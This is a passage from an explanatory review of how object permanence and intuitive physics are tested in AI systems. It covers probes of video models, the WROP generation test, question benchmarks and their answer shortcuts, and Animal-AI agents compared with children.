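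Networks that never trained on video also show a gap between their test scores and what they retain of hidden objects. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) ran videos through networks trained only on still images and measured how smoothly the features changed from frame to frame. On their own, four such networks each chose the impossible video in 59 to 62% of IntPhys 2 pairs, slightly more often than V-JEPA 2 (57.5%). Using whichever network gave the most extreme result raised this to 93.3%. That gain is surprisingly large for four weak signals, so the single-network scores are a safer guide.

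Internò and colleagues also compared one network's signal with brain recordings from people who watched objects go behind a screen. While the objects were hidden, the brain signal stayed high, as expected if people were keeping track of them, but the network's signal fell almost to zero. Once the objects came out, the network's signal was higher than in the matching possible video if there was one object too many, and lower if one was missing. A signal can therefore differ between possible and impossible videos without tracking the objects while they are hidden. Internò and colleagues do not claim that these networks represent physics.

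### Do video generators know more than they show?

Video diffusion models generate footage by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Their videos often break physical rules, but their internal features might still distinguish possible events from impossible ones. Esmati, Nath and colleagues tested this on three generators, WAN, LTX and CogVideoX, in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026).

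Researchers took videos from IntPhys and InfLevel and ran each generator backwards, from the finished video to noise, in 100 steps. They recorded the features in each layer and trained linear probes on them to classify single videos as possible or impossible. With WAN's features, the probes averaged 81% across the two sets, compared with 71% for the large V-JEPA 2. On IntPhys 2, every model scored between about 55% and 68%.

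Esmati and colleagues describe these generators as models that "know more than they show". The generators work on a compressed code that a separate network makes from the video, rather than directly on pixels. A linear probe on that code scored 50%, so the team concluded that the generator itself produces the information about physics while removing noise.

That is a claim that the generators' competence exceeds their performance, but the experiment tests only their competence. The probes show what a generator's features contain when it processes video it did not make. Esmati and colleagues did not have the generators continue the same scenes and count the mistakes, so they cannot tell whether a generator had the right information when it produced the wrong event.

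A successful probe doesn't show that the generator uses the information the probe finds. When Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer of WAN at a time, noise in the early layers most reduced the plausibility of the resulting videos, as judged by the probes. Yet the probes worked best around the 22nd of 30 layers. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) adds that the amount of physics a probe finds depends on the type of probe. On one set of minimal pairs, linear probes found little, while more flexible probes found much more in the same features.

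Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, objects to the idea of hidden knowledge. At each step, a diffusion model estimates the finished result from its internal features and the noisy input. If a probe does better on the features than on the estimate, the estimate may still contain all the same information in a form that is harder for the probe to read.

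Ghorbani tested this on generators of human movement, where one can calculate balance and flight exactly from the positions of the joints. When the methods for reading the features and the estimate were equally well tuned, adding the features to the estimate improved predictions of balance and flight by at most 0.01, on scales where 1 is perfect. The one clear exception came early in the generation process, when one model's features held information about how fast a jumping body would fall that its estimate gained only later.

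Ghorbani also retested the compressed code that had seemed to contain no information about physics. A linear probe given the size of the changes from one frame to the next, rather than the code itself, picked the impossible video in 78% of IntPhys pairs. So the code did contain a signal, which weakens the argument that the signal must have come from the generator.

However, the signal may not reflect physics. The simple detector that Villar-Corrales and colleagues built also compares how much two videos change, and it succeeds because of noise at the cut. Esmati and colleagues' probes were trained on labelled IntPhys videos and could have learned the same shortcut. Their InfLevel results don't have this problem because those videos are real. Testing the probes on the repaired IntPhys videos would show how much their other results depend on the noise.

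*Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026) comes closer to connecting internal features with output. It trained probes on generated videos that people had labelled for plausibility. Using the probes to choose among unfinished videos made the results more plausible without changing the generator. The features therefore hold information about which videos will turn out plausible, though this is not necessarily knowledge that is missing from the generator's output.

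### WROP: having generators finish the scene

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, judge video generators by what they produce. Their test, WROP, gives a model the first half of an animated scene and a written prompt, and has it generate the second half. The 300 test scenes come from 150 programs, two from each, and each program can produce thousands of variations on one event. A typical scene lasts five seconds, with the important event in the second half.

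| Task family | Programs | What the model must generate | Top-rated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving object passes behind something | 26 | The same object coming out the other side | Seedance 2.5 |
| Screen covers a still scene | 29 | The same objects in the same places | PWM-WROP |
| Object in a container | 35 | The object in its container, wherever that has moved | Wan 3.0 Prime |
| Obstruction | 20 | A ball that stops at a barrier or fits through its opening | Seedance 2.5 |
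| Lost support | 21 | A fall that begins when the support goes | MiniMax H3 |
| Collision | 19 | Objects that bounce apart, with none added or lost | MiniMax H3 |

The first three families test object permanence and the other three test solidity. One container scene is a variation on the shell game. Three identical cups sit on a turntable, with a ball under the front one, and the turntable makes a half turn. In the correct ending, the cup now at the back is lifted. In Seedance 2.5's video, thet​able turned correctly, but the cup at the front was lifted and the ball was there.

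Twenty people compared the results. They watched the first half of a scene, read the prompt, and saw two continuations without knowing which models had made them. They then chose the better one or called it a tie. Zhang and colleagues turned 361 such judgments into ratings on the Elo scale, best known from chess, with an average of 1500. If model A has a rating of R<sub>A</sub> and model B has R<sub>B</sub>, then:

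chance that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

Of the 14 models, Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 tied for first at 1724. PWM-WROP, which Zhang and colleagues trained themselves, came third at 1680, and Seedance 2.5 came fourth at 1650. The other ten ranged from 1518 down to 1248. Among models that directly extend a clip, Grok Imagine came next after PWM-WROP, at 1457. The formula predicts that people would prefer PWM-WROP to Grok Imagine about 78% of the time.

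PWM-WROP was trained on 1.5 million scenes from the same 150 programs that produced the test. Its rating shows that a model can learn to continue scenes of these kinds, but not that it could continue unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues also didn't include the model they started from in the comparison, so the ratings don't show how much the training helped.

### What people's preferences can measure

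An Elo rating only ranks models against each other, so the top model could get most scenes wrong and still come first if the others did worse. WROP therefore gives no percentage to compare with an IntPhys score, and it gives no human result.

The raters also had to weigh together whether the continuation matched the prompt, whether the motion looked natural and plausible, and whether objects stayed solid and kept existing. A continuation could win on the first two criteria and fail the third. Seedance 2.5 has the highest rating for obstruction, but in one obstruction scene it showed a ball rolling through a hole in a barrier that was only half as wide as the ball. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the most common failure in that scene.

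That first place may also be partly luck. Each pair of models was compared about four times across the whole test. Each solidity family had only 36 to 44 comparisons among all 14 models, or about five or six per model. Zhang and colleagues warn that the rankings within families indicate tendencies, not significant differences.

The models also used the first half in different ways. Four extended it, while three, including both joint winners, used it as a reference and generated the whole event from scratch. The other seven redrew the existing footage frame by frame, which Zhang and colleagues say prevents them from showing what happens next. A low rating for one of those seven may therefore have little to do with object permanence.

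PWM-WROP came third with raters despite an output of only 320 by 192 pixels, so they were not simply rewarding the sharpest picture. Automatic comparison with the correct ending can mislead because a video that repaints a still background can closely match the correct one without ever bringing the hidden object back. A video that brings the object back slightly late also loses points. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat these scores as secondary.

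Other tests have found similar failures without ranking models by preference. *MemoBench* (2026) has 360 reference videos in which objects disappear and come back, and scores generators partly on whether the objects reappear properly. None of the ten generators it tested did this reliably. Some of its scores come from a language model, a method Zhang and colleagues avoid because they think such models reason poorly about physical events. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) tested 23 models and found that they had most trouble with an object that changed while out of view but stayed in the same place. When the camera turned back, the room was still there, but the object might be in the wrong state or missing.

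## Asking models questions about physical scenes

Questions with one right answer give each model its own score, which researchers can compare with chance and with human performance. People's preferences can only rank video generators against each other. Questions also work on language models that take only text, which researchers tested first.

### From text to video

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) contains about 21,000 questions, each with a goal and two solutions from which the model picks one. In one question, the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the solutions are to blow into a tin can and close it with a rubber band, or to do the same with a trash bag. Guessing is right half the time. People got 94.9% right, and the best model, Facebook's RoBERTa, got 77.1% after training on more than 16,000 of the questions.

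Bisk and colleagues expected language models to struggle because people rarely write down obvious facts, such as that a toothpick is bad for applying eyeshadow. To get unusual questions, they showed writers a page from Instructables, a website of do-it-yourself projects. The writers then made up a goal, a solution that works and a similar one that doesn't. In about 60% of the questions, the two solutions differ by only a word or two.

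In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) used photographs instead of descriptions. They showed five models 100 photographs of towers made of two to four wooden blocks and asked whether each tower was stable. Guessing is again right about half the time, and the 107 people who took the test averaged only 65.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4V did slightly better than chance (p = 0.028), and no other model reliably did. With 100 pictures, luck can easily move a score by five points, and people were only about 16 points above guessing, so the test reveals little about how close a model is to people.

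*GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2023) tests models on video. It uses a game engine to recreate 16 tests based on infant research, covering object permanence, solidity, gravity and five other principles. Each test has 128 plausible and 128 implausible ten-second videos. Models are told that the video comes from a simulator and must answer yes or no when asked whether, for example, the ball's trajectory is plausible given how objects behave on Earth. People were right about 80% of the time, while all seven models scored at or below the 50% expected from guessing.

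*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) covers a wider range of abilities that people develop early. It tested 230 models on 1,503 questions, using 11 ways of prompting them. The models consistently did worse on basic abilities than on more advanced ones. The researchers also edited images so that the right answer changed, to see whether models had relied on other cues in the picture. Larger models still relied on such cues.

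### How newer models score

GPT-4V and the models in GRASP are now several generations old. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on multiple-choice questions from 76 existing video benchmarks. On the spatial and physical questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 80%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71% and human volunteers scored 56%. Without the video, GPT-6 Astra got 19% of the whole set right, so it wasn't answering from the wording of the questions alone.

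This doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra has better intuitive physics than people. Video-Index covers far more than object permanence and solidity, and many of its questions require patience. One question, which none of the leading models solved, was how many price tags a shopper touched after closing a drawer. The models could also use software to crop, enlarge and search the video. Claude Opus 5 checked the answer key, which may favour models that tend to agree with Claude.

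### Right answers without the evidence

Song and colleagues chose the Video-Index questions after checking 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks to find out how little a model needed to see to do well. They gave models only the answer options, then added the question, then other questions from the same benchmark. They next added a single frame or written captions, and finally tried the frames in random order or a tenth of the video. They counted a benchmark as broken if a model with this limited input came within five points of the score that Gemini 3.5 Flash got from 32 frames in order.

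| The least a model needed | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Answer options | 17 |
| Options and question | 13 |
| Other questions from the same benchmark as well | 5 |
| One frame, or captions | 27 |
| Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| More than any of these | 38 |

The wording of the answer options can reveal which one is right. ExAct is a set of questions about expert comments on people's technique in sport and other skills. Claude Opus 5 got 240 out of 300 right when it saw only the five options, without the question or the video. In one case, the right option was the only one that said "participant" instead of "player".

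Some benchmarks were broken because they were too hard, not because their wording leaked the answers. Gemini scored close to chance on them even with the video, so a model without the video could easily match its score.

Models could solve 19% of the benchmarks released up to 2024 without seeing any picture, and 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suspect the share rose because language models now help write the questions.

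Bisk and colleagues tried to remove wording cues from PIQA. They trained a language model, BERT, on 5,000 of their questions, used it to turn the others into features, and threw out questions that simple classifiers could answer from those features. This removes only the cues that BERT picks up, and it makes the test especially hard for BERT, which scored lowest of the three models they tested (66.8%).

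A separate problem is that single frames can contain cues to the answer. A video of a ball rolling behind a screen tests object permanence only if the model has to combine frames from before and after the ball disappears. In the 51 benchmarks where Song and colleagues could test this fully, models typically kept 96% of their accuracy when the frames were in random order. Most of those questions evidently don't depend on the order of events.

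A model may also have seen the test during training. Instructables is public, and Bisk and colleagues thought it reasonable that models trained on large parts of the web might eventually beat people at PIQA. A high score today could therefore come from a better grasp of materials or from having the relevant page in the training data. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that their models had memorised the block towers, because someone would have had to match the pictures to answers stored in separate files. This argument is weaker for later models because the team has put its data online.

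Keeping the answers private is safer. *CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) contains questions about causes and effects in videos of real events. Developers must submit their model's answers to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* to get a score on the 793 pairs of questions in its private set. They must do the same for 344 of the IntPhys 2 videos.

### Removing the video

In *ChronoPhyBench*, Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how much models rely on language when they answer physics questions. They collected over 10,000 real videos of physical events and had Google's Gemini write captions and questions, which experts corrected. They asked models the questions with and without the video. They also asked 5,000 questions whose text contradicted the video, for example by describing a train as moving left when it moved right.

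| Model | With video | Without video | With video and misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.2% | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.4% | 93.9% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 90.0% | 48.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 90.1% | 85.2% | 44.0% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 84.7% | 78.6% | 44.7% |

Every model scored between three and six points lower without the video. Because 95% of the questions could be answered without it, GPT-5.4's high score in the first column does not show that it understood these events almost perfectly.

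Zhu and colleagues conclude that leading models often bypass visual reasoning entirely. The last column makes me-too conclusions about every model hard to defend.

A model that ignored the video should do badly when the text is false, as the three smallest models did. GPT-5.4 still got 93.7% right, so it probably uses the video when it has to. Its score without the video shows that most of these questions don't need one. Models might also be able to answer some of the misleading questions from the text alone, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how models did on those questions without the video.

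The other two tasks use pictures as the answer options, which makes guessing from words much harder. In the first, the model is shown the start of an event and picks the frame that comes next. GPT-5.5 was right 72.5% of the time with three options and 70.5% with six, where random guessing gives 33% and 17%. GPT-5.4 scored 52.5% and 37.5%, despite its near-perfect score on the written questions.

In the second task, the model puts shuffled frames in order. GPT-5.5 sorted three frames correctly 72% of the time and four frames 40.5% of the time. Zhu and colleagues call this kind of drop a "combinatorial collapse". Much of it is to be expected, because three frames contain three pairs to put in order and four frames contain six. If we treat the pairs as independent, a model that gets each pair right 90% of the time will sort three frames correctly 73% of the time (0.9³) and four frames 53% of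 the time (0.9⁶). The chance of guessing the right order also falls, from 17% to 4%.

### Minimal video pairs

*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) keeps written questions but changes the scoring. Its benchmark, MVP, has about 55,000 questions on videos from nine sources, including robot recordings and intuitive physics tests. Each video is paired with another that looks much the same and has the same question but the opposite answer. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos.

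Suppose the question is whether a ball ends up left or right of a box. A model that relies only on the wording will give the same answer for both videos, because the wording is identical. It gets one video right and one wrong, which would score 50% if each video were graded separately but scores zero here because both answers must be right. A model that guesses separately for each video has a ½ × ½ = ¼ chance of getting both right, so the chance level is 25%.

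The best open model scored 40.2% and people scored 92.9%. How much the model knew depends on what it did when it didn't know. Let k be the share of pairs it can really answer:

if it guesses separately on the rest, pair score = k + (1 − k)/4

if it gives the same answer twice on the rest, pair score = k

A score of 40.2% therefore means the model could answer about 20% of the pairs in the first case and 40% in the second. Ordinary scoring would have produced a higher score in both cases.

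| What the model does | Single videos right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer twice | 50% | 0% |
| Always guesses separately | 50% | 25% |
| Knows 20% of pairs, guesses separately on the rest | 60% | 40% |
| Knows 40% of pairs, gives the same answer twice on the rest | 70% | 40% |

Pairing videos cancels out only the cues that both share. The two videos in an IntPhys pair were almost identical, but a detector could still tell them apart by the noise at the cut. Pairing also doesn't help if the model saw both answers in training.

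A single frame can also reveal the answer if the two videos in a pair end differently. *TimeBlind* (2026) tries to prevent this with pairs that have the same static content and differ only in how events unfold. The best of more than 20 models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, distinguished the two videos in 48.2% of cases, compared with 98.2% for people. *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (2026) asks what happened, when and where, because a model can correctly name an event without having found it in the video.

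### Wrong answers that have little to do with physics

A model can also fail a physics question because it misperceives the scene or can't handle the question's format. Jassim and colleagues checked for this with simpler videos, in which a ball or cube sits on a table or a ball rolls across it. They asked about each video in three ways. In the yes-or-no version, the model had to answer whether a statement such as "the ball is red" was true. These are the results for one model, the smaller Video-LLaMA.

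| Question about | Yes or no | Yes or no, after an open question | Open question | Guessing on the open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 49.6% | 79.7% | 93.2% | 25% |
| Shape | 49.1% | 69.4% | 87.2% | 50% |
| Direction of movement | 48.7% | 45.3% | 14.1% | 25% |
| Side of a barrier | 50.1% | 46.9% | 28.9% | 50% |

Video-LLaMA could name a ball's colour but could not correctly answer yes-or-no questions about it, so a test that used only those questions would have wrongly suggested that the model couldn't recognise colours. It also couldn't tell which way a ball was rolling, however the question was worded. If a model can't tell a ball's direction, asking it whether the ball's path is plausible doesn't test its understanding of physics.

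The physics questions were all yes-or-no. Two model families answered yes to almost everything on the simpler videos, and Jassim and colleagues marked any reply that didn't begin with "yes" or "no" as wrong, so some scores fell below chance. They tried other prompts for the physics questions, without success. When they replaced the videos with written descriptions, the Video-LLaMA models still scored only 50 to 54%, while GPT-4 scored 75%, so poor vision was not Video-LLaMA's only problem.

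Newer models still have problems of this kind, but fewer. When Song and colleagues changed the order of the answer options, Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer on 37% of questions in a typical benchmark. How a model receives the video matters even more. Claude Opus 5 scored about 20 points higher on the same Video-Index questions when it could inspect the video with tools than when it received a fixed set of small frames.

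Zhu and colleagues gave each model eight frames per video. They found that models often skipped ahead when picking the next frame, for example by choosing a full splash over the moment a drop touches the water. They take this as a failure to follow events step by step. But a full splash does follow from a falling drop, so the models may have understood the physics and misjudged how soon the next frame came.

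Sometimes the answer key is at fault. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) found questions in LVBench, a benchmark of long videos, where two options are identical but only one counts as correct.

### What questions do well

Testing models with questions is inexpensive because a program can mark the answers. The same test can therefore run on hundreds of models, and the core-knowledge study tested 230. Collecting human answers for comparison is also inexpensive. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues paid each participant £1.50 plus a bonus of up to £1 for about eight minutes' work, for a total of at most £268.

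Low cost also makes large tests possible. The benchmarks that Song and colleagues checked contain over 528,000 questions, although many are near-duplicates. They found that a typical sample of 200 questions had only about as much variety as 32 completely different ones.

Asking questions also helps locate where a model fails. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues asked models for the background colour, then for the colours of the blocks from top to bottom, and then whether the tower would stand. Nearly every model could name the background, but most had trouble with the blocks, and a model that can't list the blocks in a tower can't be expected to judge its balance. GPT-4V and Claude 3 could list them and still did little better than chance on stability, so their difficulty came after identifying the blocks. An experimenter can separate these steps in a few minutes by changing the question, which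 is much harder when a model has to steer a body through a room.

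## Animal-AI: animal cognition experiments for artificial agents

Animal-AI is a simulated arena where researchers run animal cognition experiments on agents, which are programs that control a virtual body. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced it in *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019). They were concerned that developers usually train and test an agent in the same game, or slight variations of it, so the agent can do well without understanding anything.

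Psychologists who study animals face a similar problem. Matthew Crosby, one of Animal-AI's creators, told IEEE Spectrum that these psychologists want to know why an animal succeeds in getting food out of an apparatus. It may have figured out how the apparatus works, or it may be repeating something it learned by trial and error.

### The arena and the score

In a later paper, also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) describe a square arena 40 units wide and an agent one unit wide. Coloured balls stand in for food. Green and yellow balls both add points, but only a green one ends the test. Touching a red ball or a red patch of floor ends the test in failure. Researchers build each test from walls, ramps, tunnels and pushable blocks, and a physics engine simulates gravity, friction and collisions.

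The agent receives an image of the arena from its own position. At each step it can move forwards, move backwards or stay where it is, and can combine any of these with a six-degree turn to either side, which makes nine possible actions. Researchers can turn off the lights, which makes the image black, or freeze the agent at the start so that it has to watch before it can act.

In animal laboratories, researchers often withhold food before an experiment so that the animal is keen to find it. Animal-AI creates similar pressure with a score that falls over time:

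score = points collected − n / t

Here n is the number of steps taken and t is the maximum the test allows. If a ball is worth 1 point and the limit is 250 steps, an agent that reaches the ball in 100 steps scores 1 − 100/250 = 0.6, and one that never reaches it scores −1. Each test has a pass mark. If the pass mark were 0.5, an agent that went to the right place but took 150 steps would score 0.4 and fail.

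### The Animal-AI Olympics

The original test set has 300 tests in ten levels of 30. Each test has three variants that differ in small ways, such as where the agent starts, for a total of 900 variants. The easiest tests put food in an open arena, and the hardest require the agent to use blocks as tools.

In 2019, the creators held the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition with more than 60 entries. Developers could build any training arenas from the available objects, but they did not see the tests. *Challenge Accepted* (2019) explains that the organisers hid the tests to keep the comparison with animals close, since animals do not know an experiment in advance either. According to GoodAI's *Animal olympics results*, entrants knew only the names and brief descriptions of the categories, and their only feedback was a score for each category.

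*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) reports the results, sorting the 900 variants into 12 categories instead of ten levels. The best score on object permanence was 25.6%. The average was 8.0%, even though it included only entries that had beaten a simple hand-written program overall. That program steered towards the colours of food and away from the colours of danger, and it passed none of the object permanence tests. The best score was 88.4% on simple mazes with two visible options, but only 9.5% on tool use.

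Some failures had little to do with the ability a category was meant to test. The average entry did worse than the hand-written program on tests of support and gravity. Many agents ignored food in the top half of their view, probably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground.

The winning agent, Trrrrr, was trained by reinforcement learning, like most entries. Its developer, Denys Makoviichuk, had added a small reward for upward movement to encourage it to climb ramps. In a test where food dropped out of sight into a hole, Trrrrr circled on a large ramp instead of searching, possibly because of this added reward.

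### Children and agents on the same tests

In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) compared the competition's agents with children aged six to ten. They picked four tests at random from each level and turned them into an online game. Of the 107 children who gave at least partial data, 59 finished all 40 tests. The researchers excluded seven of the 59 who did too badly on the four easiest tests, some of whom may have had technical problems, and compared the other 52 with the agents. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues later used the data from all 59.

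The same rule removed far more of the agents. Of the 54 with results on every test, only 30 did well enough on the easiest four to stay in the comparison, so the study left out the weakest agents.

The children steered with arrow keys. They had twice as long as the agents because adults in a pilot study could not solve several tests within the agents' time limit. On average, children earned 61% of the available points and agents 34%. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen agent scored higher than a randomly chosen child, with ties counting as half. If the groups had performed equally well, this chance would be 50%.

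| Level | What the agent has to do | Chance that the agent did better |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food | Reach food in an open arena | 35% |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the best of several visible rewards | 43% |
| 3. Obstacles | Find a way around or over fixed objects | 3% |
| 4. Avoidance | Reach food without touching dangerous floor | 17% |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Work out where food must be, or get it down from a support | 13% |
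| 6. Generalisation | Solve earlier kinds of test with new colours and shapes | 10% |
| 7. Internal models | Keep going while the lights go on and off | 19% |
| 8. Object permanence and memory | Find food that has moved out of sight | 5% |
| 9. Number | Choose the larger amount of food, which may be hidden | 14% |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use blocks to get food that is out of reach | 25% |

The groups differed reliably on every level except the first two. The agents also came fairly close to the children on level 10, but because the children did badly too. Object permanence produced the second-largest gap, after obstacles. On one obstacle test, the competition's top two agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, kept driving into a transparent wall with food behind it.

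Both of these agents did better than most children on level 7, which required steering through periods of darkness. The agents received their own speed as numbers at every step, while the children had to read it from a display during a timed game, so the agents' better performance may not show that they kept track of things they could not see.

Two of the four tests on level 8 involved a choice between hiding places, and the average child beat both agents on each. In the third, two balls went out of sight and the agent had to collect both. Ironbar did about as well as the average child, though neither did well. In the fourth, a ball rolled out of a danger zone and behind a wall. Ironbar succeeded, while the average child did poorly. An agent that searched thoroughly but did not remember where the food had gone might produce this pattern, since it would have trouble mainly when it had to choose.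 Four tests are too few to be confident in this explanation.

The game is also not a pure test of the children's understanding. Older children did not score reliably higher than younger ones, but children who often played video games with a joystick tended to fall into a different performance group from the rest. The children played at home without a researcher, so a parent or older sibling could have helped.

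### Three ways to find a hidden ball

Suppose an agent watches a green ball roll from the middle of the arena and disappear behind one of two walls. The agent then goes behind that wall and touches the ball. It may have remembered the ball and understood that it was still there. It may also have gone to where it last saw the ball and searched from there, or wandered around until it found the ball.

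In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) use several versions of this test to tell these strategies apart. In the control version, the ball rolls to one side but stays in view. In the blackout version, the lights go out while the ball is still equally far from both sides of the arena, and come back on once it is behind a wall. The agent has to work out which side the ball is on from the ball's direction, or from the walls if only one could hide it.

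| Strategy | Ball stays in view | Ball rolls behind a wall | Blackout, then ball behind a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember the ball and work out where it went | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Go to where the ball was last visible | Finds it | Finds it | Has to guess the side |
| Explore at random | Finds it by luck | Finds it by luck | Finds it by luck |

An agent exploring at random can pass any version of a task, so a single pass is weak evidence. Researchers need many trials and an estimate of how often an agent would pass by luck.

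The blackout version also has a loophole, because an agent that always goes behind the largest wall will often find the ball. Voudouris and colleagues therefore also use a cup test, in which the ball falls into one of three enclosures of equal size. A ramp leads into each enclosure, but the agent cannot get back out, so it can choose only once. An agent that chooses at random will be right one time in three, and has about a 2% chance of passing seven or more out of ten such tests.

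An agent can pass the cup test by going to where the ball was last visible, and can often pass the blackout version by going behind the largest wall. Each shortcut fails on the other test, but an agent that combined them could still pass many of the tests. Random exploration would do badly on both over enough trials.

It is also debatable whether going to where the ball was last visible is only a shortcut. The agent has to remember a place after the ball disappears, which is part of what object permanence requires. But it does not need to represent the ball as still existing, and it would search the same way if the ball had ceased to exist.

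### O-PIAAGETS

These tests come from O-PIAAGETS, a collection of more than 12,000 Animal-AI tests of object permanence. The name stands for Object-Permanence in Animal-AI: Generalisable Test Suites, and is a play on Piaget's. In their 2024 study, Voudouris and colleagues used three families of tests from it:

- The **cup task** comes from a set of tests for primates. In the control version, the walls are transparent or missing, so the ball stays visible.
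- The **grid task** comes from the same set. From a high ramp, the agent watches a ball fall into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor and then has to drop into the right hole. In the control version, the holes are too shallow to hide the ball.
- The **chick task** is the test with the rolling ball, based on experiments by Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) with newly hatched chicks.

The visible versions help show whether the hiding itself causes the difficulty, as did the trials in which Munakata and colleagues left an infant's toy in plain view.

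Voudouris and colleagues tested two learning methods. PPO, which Trrrrr also used in a customised form, makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. Dreamer-v3 also learns to predict what will happen next. The researchers trained five agents with each method, on different mixtures of tasks, for 2 to 10 million steps. Agents 1 to 3 never trained with hidden balls, while agents 4 and 5 also practised on 300 of the hidden-ball tests.

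For comparison, they ran several programs that acted at random and one that followed fixed rules. The rule-following program approached any ball it could see, avoided danger and steered around walls, but had no memory. They also tested 30 children aged four to seven, who used a hand-held controller in a laboratory. The agents took 4,202 tests, of which 1,830 hid the ball. The children took 38 of the hidden-ball tests, after a tutorial with 11 simpler ones.

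The table gives the percentage of tests passed.

| Player | Basic tasks | Cups, ball visible | Cups, ball hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick task, visible | Chick task, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 34 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Rules without memory | 99 | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| PPO 3 | 37 | 6 | 0 | 37 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Dreamer 1 | 80 | 4 | 2 | 44 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
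| Dreamer 3 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Dreamer 4 | 11 | 6 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 25 |
| Children | 99 | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |

The grid task gave the clearest result. Dreamer 3 did as well as the children when the ball was visible, so it could evidently control its body and get into the right hole. When the hole hid the ball, the children's score barely changed, while Dreamer 3's fell from 70% to 6%.

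The cup task shows much less about the trained agents. Dreamer 3 passed only 1% of the tests with a visible ball, so its failure with a hidden one could have many causes. Random programs are also a weak comparison here, because they passed only 7% of the hidden-ball tests, while an agent that can climb a ramp but picks a cup at random would be expected to pass one in three. The children passed 61%, well above both figures.

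Dreamer 4 passed only about a quarter of the tests in the chick task whether or not the ball was visible, and it had practised on some hidden-ball tests, so its similar scores are weak evidence that hiding the ball made no difference. The program without memory passed 49% of the hidden tests, about what an agent would score by picking one of two sides at random. No trained agent did better than that program on the chick task, and the program came closer to the children on this task than on the other two. The scores combine trials with and without blackouts, so readers can't tell from them whether an agent relied on where the ball was last visible.

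The children's results also have gaps. Surprisingly, they did worse on the cup test with a visible ball than on tests with hidden balls, though the difference was not reliable. They played only one cup test with a visible ball, during the tutorial, while they were still learning the game. Unlike in the earlier study, scores rose with age, from 68% at four to 86% at seven, but only three children were seven.

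Voudouris and colleagues conclude that only the children showed robust object permanence. They limit this conclusion to agents with the settings and training they used. That is sensible, because more varied training often made the agents worse. Dreamer 1, which trained only on basic tasks, passed 80% of them, while Dreamer 5, which trained on all the visible tasks and some hidden ones as well, passed 10%.

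### An animal's test and an agent's training

Crosby and colleagues note that an experimenter testing an animal, such as a crow, can assume that it is able to move, recognises relevant features of its surroundings and is motivated to get food. The experimenter can then concentrate on the ability being tested. An artificial agent may lack any of these prerequisites, as the entries that ignored food above them showed. A failure that would be informative in a crow may therefore show only that the agent never learned to notice food in that position.

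Successes are harder to compare as well. Crosby and colleagues explain that a valid test must rule out animals that have only learned a series of actions that happens to work. Experimenters therefore vary the materials and often count only an animal's first attempt. Newly hatched chicks have had very little time to learn that looking behind screens is useful, but an agent can train for millions of steps in the arena where it will be tested, being rewarded for whatever works there. If it has often found food behind walls, it may go behind them whether or not it remembers that food is there.

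The 2019 competition dealt with this by keeping the tests secret, but Crosby and colleagues have since published all 900. Passing them is now weaker evidence unless an agent's developers can show that it did not train on them. The most convincing evidence of object permanence would come from an agent that trained only with visible balls and then found hidden ones at its first attempt. Dreamer 3, which had that kind of training, failed to do this.

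Training on the tests does not guarantee a good score, however. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues trained Dreamer-v3 and PPO for 25 million steps, eventually including one variant of every test in the original set, and then tested them on all three variants. In the competition, Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th out of 64 and PPO 61st, with PPO one place below a program that acted at random. Yet ironbar, which came second in 2019, also used a form of PPO and trained for only 20 million steps, on arenas that its developer had designed. A low score can therefore result more from poor training than from a limit of the learning method.

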